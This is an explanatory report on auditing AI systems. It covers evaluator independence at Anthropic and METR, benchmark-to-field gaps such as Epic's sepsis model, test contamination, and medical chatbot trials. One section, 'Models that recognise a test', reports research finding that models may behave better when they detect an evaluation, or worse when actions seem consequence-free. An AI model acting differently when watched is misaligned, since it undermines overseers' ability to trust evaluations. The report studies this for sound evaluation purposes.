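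Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider access for a METR team, similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company supplied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

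Here too, the private evidence differed from the public account. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

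Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

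METR's record is a partial answer. Besides the criticisms above, METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier risk report had not adequately supported its own conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. An auditor that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish that. But readers can't tell from the record which questions METR might have pressed harder if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

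Anthropic says it redacted details because they could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers this especially risky because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. A financial auditor's short opinion is useful because readers know which rules the auditor applied. Experts are still working out the rules for AI, so they need to see the evidence to argue about it.

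### Can any criterion be neutral?

A more basic objection is that no audit can be objective, because no criterion is free of values. Choosing equal precision over equal false-positive rates favours some people's interests over others'. Even a factual finding involves values, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953. An auditor has to decide how much evidence is enough to call a chatbot safe, and that should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Collecting more data makes a mistake less likely, but the auditor still has to decide when there is enough.

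This argument is sound about the choice of criteria, and it is one reason to care who writes them, but it doesn't show that the audit itself must be arbitrary. Like ForHumanity, Lam and colleagues want auditors to apply precise public criteria. Someone who thinks the four-fifths rule is too lenient can still calculate that 21 ÷ 30 is 0.70, and will get the same result whether or not she likes the company.

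The reply works less well where the criteria leave room for discretion. Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate the ratio but lets employers judge whether their tool is covered, and much of the bias can enter through that judgment. A criterion such as "the risk is low" gives the auditor even more discretion. An auditor can reduce this discretion by preregistering the cases, the measure and the evidence that would change the verdict.

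### What would settle it

To test outputs, an auditor could run paired tests on a tool and compare its live rates between groups. If the paired tests found nothing but the live rates differed, the auditor would next look for indirect causes, such as career breaks, or for real differences between the applicants. Publishing the counts of right and wrong decisions for each group would let anyone calculate every fairness measure. The counts would also show how much equalising one rate would worsen another. Experiments can't settle who should be worse off as a result, so a legislature or regulator would have to decide that in advance.

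To test grading, auditors could give the same blinded replies to model graders from several vendors and to two separate panels of experts. They could then measure how much more each model favored its own vendor's product than the other graders did, and use the agreement between the panels to judge how much accuracy to reasonably require. If a model agreed with each panel about as well as the panels agreed with each other, and showed no extra preference for its vendor's product, there would be little reason to insist on human graders for that task.

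Researchers could test auditors by repeating the Gujarat experiment with AI systems. They would plant known faults in several chatbots, then randomly decide whether each audit firm is chosen and paid by the vendor or appointed and paid from a common fund. If both groups of firms reported the same faults, payment by the vendor would matter less than critics fear. To test conclusions based on redacted evidence, a second team, not chosen by the company, could examine the same confidential material without knowing the first team's conclusions. If the two teams disagreed about how well the company monitors its models, outsiders would know not to rely on either opinion alone.

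## Why scores change between the benchmark and the field

Even a benchmark with sound criteria and impartial graders can mispredict how well a chatbot will do with a clinic's patients. An auditor who finds a gap between the benchmark and field results has to work out its cause, because the remedy depends on it. If the clinic's patients have harder problems than the test cases, the clinic can send the patients with the hardest problems to a nurse. If the vendor trained the chatbot on the test, the clinic should disregard the score.

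### A different mix of cases

A system's accuracy in the field depends on which cases it meets:

field accuracy = (share of type 1 × accuracy on type 1) + (share of type 2 × accuracy on type 2) + …

A chatbot that gets 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard cases right would have an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% if a fifth of the cases were hard. If three fifths were hard, its accuracy would be 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

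To check whether a different mix of messages explains the gap between the benchmark and clinic scores, a doctor sorts the benchmark's items and a random sample of the clinic's messages into the same types, without seeing the chatbot's answers. The auditor then reweights the benchmark score to match the clinic's mix. If the reweighted score is 68% and the chatbot gets 69% right at the clinic, the mix explains nearly all of the gap. If the chatbot gets only 55% right, the auditor has to look for another cause.

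Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when the benchmark has few items of a type that is common in the field. With 400 easy and 100 hard items, the margin of error grows from 2.6 points to 5.9. The method also assumes that the clinic's hard cases are about as hard as the benchmark's.

A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows the effect of case mix. The tool is made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of health-record software. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran its second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1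 is perfect). About two thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and many were probably easy to rank as low-risk. The 0.75 is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants the tool for its admitted patients.

### When the condition is rare

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test finds, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. If both are 90%, the value of a positive result still depends on prevalence, which is how common the condition is. For 1,000 patients:

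| | Half have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True cases found | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% | 18 ÷ 116 = 16% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

A chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether its scores will change in the field. Measuring how well a chatbot recognises emergencies requires many examples of them, so emergencies are often much more common in the benchmark than in the clinic. The auditor can correct for this by recalculating the results with the clinic's own prevalence of emergencies.

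Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*) ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, but only 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If half of all patients had had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would have meant that 83% of flagged patients had it.

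Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups of patients. When the sepsis tool flagged a patient over 69, it was right 13.7% of the time, compared with 22.9% for patients under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), which by itself would have made flags more reliable for them. But among patients without sepsis, the tool wrongly flagged 32% of the older group and under 1% of the younger. An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity in each large group of patients before calculating how often a flag will be right.

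### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals. The tool raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

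Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained that Epic counted cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician acted on it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question. The patients also differed, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the gap came from each change.

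Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients. It would not change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Michigan's result was typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the model's first version and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. Differences in patients seem to explain some of the spread. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

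Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that each hospital can retrain on its own records. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems and set the threshold at each so that the tool caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
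|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But a threshold chosen at one site can work poorly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

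These results are encouraging, but they are a poor guide to how the model performs without retraining, because all four systems had retrained it. Doctors were also seeing the tool's alerts, which may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that formed part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider this less likely because recorded sepsis rates stayed steady and the old version had already been raising alerts. They did not measure whether the tool saved lives.

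The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. The tool produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The second measure is closer to a nurse's experience, since nurses must decide how to respond to each alert. The tool may perform better at other hospitals, because the Tufts hospitals in that study used the version without local retraining. Dutta and colleagues tested a retrained version and found an AUROC of 0.84 for individual predictions over the same eight-hour window.

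### Shortcuts and missing information

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a clue that is correlated with the right answer in the test data but doesn't help in practice. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a clue. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order adds little information.

An auditor can look for this shortcut by scoring only the predictions made before the doctor acted. When Wong and colleagues did this for the second version, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Dutta and colleagues found no fall when they used only predictions from before the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those from before the first lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. That drop may partly reflect a different mix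 of patients, because another measure of performance, which rises when sepsis is more common, went up. Overall, the second version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than critics of the first version feared.

An auditor could test a triage chatbot's benchmark by deleting the symptoms from each vignette and keeping the rest. If the chatbot still picks the right urgency level far more often than chance, the vignettes contain a clue other than the symptoms, such as emergency vignettes always being longer.

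A system can also lack information in the field that it had in the test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the tool's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42% (0.699 × 60%). An auditor can find such problems by recording which facts are available when the system has to answer, removing the others from the benchmark and running it again. For example, a vignette might give the patient's oxygen level, which most patients at home can't measure.

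Scores also depend on the tools a model is given. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software that models use to attempt the benchmark's coding tasks. A model's scores from before and after the upgrade therefore come from different set-ups, and a company with a more basic set-up may get worse results than either.

### Test items seen in training

Contamination means that a model met the test's questions or answers during training. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three ways to detect it on six models, using questions from MMLU:

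- They searched the web for 513 questions and found substantial parts of the wording, together with the answer, for 13.8%.
- They reworded 100 questions so that key terms were described indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, although GPT-4o's did not fall.
- They hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to supply the hidden one. The models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time.

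The hidden-option test is the most direct, because a model would rarely guess the exact wording of a wrong answer it had not seen. A question that is online may not have been in the training data, and a reworded question may simply be harder. Reddy and Karmakar also report signs of memorisation in 72.5% of questions, but that figure includes cases where a model filled in a word missing from the question, which a good language model can often do from context.

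Newly written questions provide a fairer baseline for detecting contamination. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the hidden-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed hidden options much more often on older public benchmarks than on new questions. They also guessed some hidden options on the new questions, so an auditor should treat only the difference between the two rates as evidence of contamination.

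How much leaked test questions matter depends on how the score is used. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models (models before their final training) that could reproduce entire test questions and answers. Giving those items no credit lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research in which inflated scores left the ranking intact. Both results are possible because the ranking changes only if some models gain more than others. A clinic choosing between chatbots may be unharmed if all their scores are 5 points too high, but a clinic that requires a score of 90% would accept a chatbot whose real score is 85%.

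### Tuning to the test

A developer can also raise a score without seeing the questions, by training the model on many tasks of the same kind and format. To look for this, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares results across benchmarks after one of them is published. If newer models gain more on that benchmark than their other results would predict, its scores may be inflated. The comparison can't distinguish this kind of training from contamination, and real progress in one skill could look similar, so the auditor still needs a new test of that skill.

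Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the damage with a simple theoretical model. How well an item separates strong systems from weak ones depends on two factors:

discriminating power = fit between the item's difficulty and current ability × (1 − exposure)

Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and covers both contamination and tuning. An item of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of its power to distinguish between systems. An item that every system gets right has almost no such power, even if nobody has seen it before.

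SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, had several of these faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. Those problems made up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a near-perfect score would have been a reason to suspect contamination.

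### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises a test, its score can overstate or understate how well it behaves in the field. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. A simple classifier that read each model's internal activity could tell the two apart with an AUROC above 0.7 in every case. This shows that the models represent some difference between the prompts, though it may be only one of format, and doesn't establish that they act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that, in open models, the ability to detect a test can differ considerably from the tendency to behave differently because of it.

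An auditor should therefore test the behaviour directly. With patients' consent, the clinic could send the model 200 real messages, each several times as the patient wrote it and several times in the style of an exam question. If the advice differs between the two versions, the benchmark's format affects the result. This may happen for ordinary reasons, as it did in the triage replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. To find out whether the model recognised a test, the auditor would need to examine its internal activity or add and remove specific signs of testing, such as "Question 14 of 60".

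### Do benchmark scores predict other results?

Checking for each cause separately takes time, so it would be useful to know how well benchmark scores predict other results overall. Two studies from August 2026 tested this statistically.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of these were "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that use tools, such as customer service. Zhu predicted the scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks, using the 96 configurations with a full set of scores. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and a summary with three underlying abilities explained 81%. That small advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

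The average correlation between the twelve benchmarks was 0.79, which is strong evidence that models which do well on one tend to do well on others. Part of that correlation exists because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date and model scale alone explained 46% of the variation in the economic scores. This trend is little help to a clinic, which usually chooses between models released within the same few months. The predictions from the simple average were also off by about half a standard deviation, so they are better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking models of similar strength.

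Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance and reported the two that failed, which makes the results more credible. However, the results cover a single leaderboard on one day, and Zhu did not check whether models with higher scores, even on the economic benchmarks, did better work for an employer.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined whether tests of common sense predict performance on tasks that require it. They tested 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, revised versions of all four, and eight later tasks, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or whether a sequence of physical events is possible.

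Some correlations were high, such as the 0.88 between the false-belief task and WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. With a reworded version of WinoGrande, the correlation was only 0.35. Most of the reliable positive correlations involved the false-belief and physical-events tasks, and several other tasks had none. On average, at most about one of the three best models on a benchmark was also among the three best on a later task.

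Gevers and Daelemans then controlled for the models' size, family and results on three tests that don't measure common sense. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The commonsense benchmarks may therefore have been measuring general ability. But with only 23 models, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and some of the estimates were still large.

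A separate analysis gave a more favourable result. The researchers trained a prediction formula on five families of models and tested it on the sixth. When the formula used only model size and the three other tests, it predicted false-belief scores in the new family less accurately than guessing the average for every model. Adding the commonsense scores allowed it to explain 48% of the variation. For physical events, adding them raised the share explained from about 4% to 45%. For sarcasm, the formula did worse than guessing the average with or without the commonsense scores.

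The later tasks may explain some of the weak results. One had only 31 questions, so a model's score could easily be 9 points too high or too low by chance, and even a perfect benchmark would have predicted that score poorly. The models were also fairly old and small, and all the later tasks were multiple-choice. The study is a good reason to doubt broad claims about common sense, but it doesn't show how well benchmarks predict performance with real users.

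### The best case for benchmarks

The best evidence that early scores carry over to the field comes from hospitals. Epic's deterioration index predicts which patients will need intensive care or die. Its AUROC was 0.80 in the company's own tests, and Patel and colleagues found an average of 0.79 across seven outside studies with about 543,000 patients. Epic's figures also ranked the two versions of its sepsis model correctly, even though those for the first version were too high.

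Defenders of benchmarks can also cite Zhu's result and argue that buyers mostly need to know how models rank. In earlier work that Zhu cites, removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed a ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.998).

This case is convincing for a first selection among systems that differ widely, but weaker for predicting how a system will perform at one site. The deterioration index scored between 0.63 and 0.85 across the patient groups in those studies, and its average could not be used to predict which hospital would get which result. Several of Epic's other tools also scored below the company's figures, including one that predicts patients' need for end-of-life care (0.76 against 0.89).

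### What would settle it

A decisive study would register benchmark scores before anyone saw field results, then compare the two across many systems and sites. For example, researchers could test 40 triage chatbots at 20 clinics with different kinds of patients. They would first publish each chatbot's overall score, its accuracy on each type of case, its release date and its average on general benchmarks. They would then use these to predict its accuracy at every clinic, with and without reweighting for the clinic's mix of cases.

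All 40 chatbots would then run silently on the same messages at each clinic, while doctors who couldn't see the chatbots' answers set the correct urgency levels. The number of chatbots matters as much as the number of messages. With 10 chatbots, a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark and field accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, which is too wide to be of much use. With 40, the interval would be about 0.35 to 0.77.

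The researchers should report how well the scores ranked the chatbots and how far predicted accuracy was from field accuracy, and repeat both analyses for chatbots released within a few months of each other. If reweighting removed most of the prediction error, clinics could rely on benchmarks that report accuracy by type of case. If the triage benchmark predicted field accuracy no better than the general average did, it would add little.

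Running the chatbots silently, with no one acting on their answers, can't show how they affect patients, so a few of them would also need a randomised trial with delayed care as the outcome. If the benchmark ranked the chatbots correctly but overstated their accuracy by ten points, a clinic could use the scores to choose a product but not to decide whether it was safe to launch.

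## What trials and field studies found

A chatbot's advice improves a patient's health only if the patient mentions the symptoms that matter, the chatbot gives the right advice, the patient recognises it as right and acts on it, and the action helps. Benchmarks mostly test whether the advice is right when the chatbot already has the facts. Trials with human users test more of these steps, though few measure whether the patient's health improves.

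### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in a medical scenario at home and decide what to do. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

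The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

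| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

When tested alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases.

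The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have done so. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which was about 43% of the time overall, and every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

The drop from 94.9% for the models to under 34.5% for the people using them probably overstates the loss of accuracy. A response counted as right if it named at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for the course of action, where models and participants alike had to give a single answer. The models chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with under 44.2% for the people using them.

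### Two breakdowns in communication

The first problem was that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, often because participants had not given them all the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model.

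The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second breakdown came after the advice, when participants often left relevant conditions out of their answers even though these had appeared in the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions. Participants had little to help them choose. One who was asked to justify a choice said the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

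If patients leave out important symptoms, the clinic's website chatbot should ask more questions. If they can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, it should give fewer suggestions and state clearly what to do next.

### Why exam questions and simulated users missed the problem

Bean and colleagues tested whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They scored each model on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared that score with how well people did when using the model. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions but its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

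An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, so neither breakdown can affect the score.

Tests with simulated users overestimated how well real participants did, although they should have been a better test because they include a conversation. The researchers gave an LLM the scenario, told it to act as the patient and had it consult another LLM, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both higher than the rates for real participants.

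The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than the real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right about what to do or all ten were wrong. When simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about 6 to 10 points better. For naming medical conditions, the simulated results did not predict the real ones at all.

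These comparisons use only ten scenarios per model, so they could have missed a moderate relationship. They are still strong evidence against approving a chatbot on the basis of good results with simulated patients. A simulated patient is an LLM with the whole scenario in its prompt. It may report the symptoms more completely than a person would, and it may find another LLM's reply easier to use.

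### Have newer models closed the gap?

The participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024, about sixteen months before the results appeared in Nature Medicine. When the trial was published, University of Oxford (2026) included the comment that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports that conclusion for three models from 2024, which current models have long surpassed. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would do better.

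In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested three newer models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, using scripted messages instead of human users (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Each of the four scripts opened vaguely and revealed the danger later. In one, a patient first blamed food poisoning for his vomiting, and only later mentioned that he had diabetes and had skipped his insulin.

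In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. When Hua and colleagues added an instruction to ask a few important questions before advising, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines in its first reply.

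Early advice isn't always wrong, and the models usually warned about danger signs. Without the instruction, they also corrected a patient's stated unsafe plan in eight of nine cases. The study had only four scripts, each run once, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it suggests that the first Oxford breakdown could still happen, because a patient who stops reading after the self-care advice may never mention the diabetes.

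A larger trial in China is closer to a repeat of the Oxford design. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants first judged a medical scenario without help, then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and revised their answers. This design can show how often people correct a wrong answer after using a chatbot and how often they abandon a right one. The trial would not cover the models available in late 2026.

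### When the user has medical training

Trained users may get more from the same kind of advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Students with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the LLM users were right and none of the control group were.

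The students probably knew better than the Oxford participants which facts to give the model and which suggestions to take seriously. But they also had harder cases, in which the control group had more to gain. The two trials therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to training.

A chatbot can also collect the patient's history and leave the decision to a doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients described their problems to a chatbot called AMIE before a clinic visit. Doctors thought this had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of cases. In 16 of 60 surveys, however, the doctor reported having no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The study shows that patients and doctors can use such a tool, but doctors' impressions are weak evidence that care improved.

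### A Kenyan clinic tool: fewer recorded errors

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied a tool called AI Consult in two ways. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the officer fills it in, and shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. Officers must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice.

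The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians at 15 clinics after Penda randomly gave half of them the AI tool. The study's headline figure is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits.

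In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The diagnostic improvement amounts to about one fewer error for every 18 visits, which implies that the error rate fell by about 5.5 percentage points, from roughly 35% to 29%.

The tool had much less effect during the first month, when clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its staff and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool before these changes, a difference that could easily have been chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Since the underlying model was the same, most of the improvement probably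 came from getting the advice to clinicians in time and persuading them to use it.

The ratings are imperfect evidence of better care. The physicians judged care from records that the tool prompts clinicians to complete, so fuller notes alone could have improved the ratings. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a diagnosis contained an error (kappa = 0.23). OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

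Patients' own reports were less clear. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

### The same tool: no clear change for patients

The second study was a cluster-randomised trial of patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research staff phoned the patients on days 3 and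 14, and a panel of family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't. An odds ratio of 0.77 means that the estimated odds were 23% lower with the tool, even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher. This can happen when one group sees more of its patients at clinics where treatment fails more often. Here is an invented example:

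| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 failed (3.0%) | 10 of 250 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 failed (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 failed (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 failed (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 failed (1.6%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the patients seen with it were at Clinic A. The adjustment corrects for this by comparing patients within the same clinic. The real trial had similar imbalances. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

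The adjusted figure is fairer than the raw one, but it depends on a statistical model based on little data, since the trial recorded only 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each. The results don't justify reporting that the tool prevented 23% of failures, or that it made care slightly worse.

### Why the trial can't exclude a modest benefit

The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues translate this into between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, with a best estimate of five fewer. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but five fewer failures per 1,000 would matter to a network that treats hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

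The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio is 0.77, failures would fall from 2% to about 1.55%. A trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming the same allowance for clustering. That is more than four times as many as this trial had. For rarer outcomes such as death or hospital admission, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that more than 100,000 patients could be needed.

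The trial confirmed that the tool improved blinded experts' ratings of the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes in 2,000 visits, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But the tool made no significant difference to correct antibiotic use, treatment of high blood pressure or referrals for malnutrition. The Nigerian clinic study likewise found that improvement depended heavily on who judged the plans.

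Clinicians also often failed to follow good advice fully. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts judged the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

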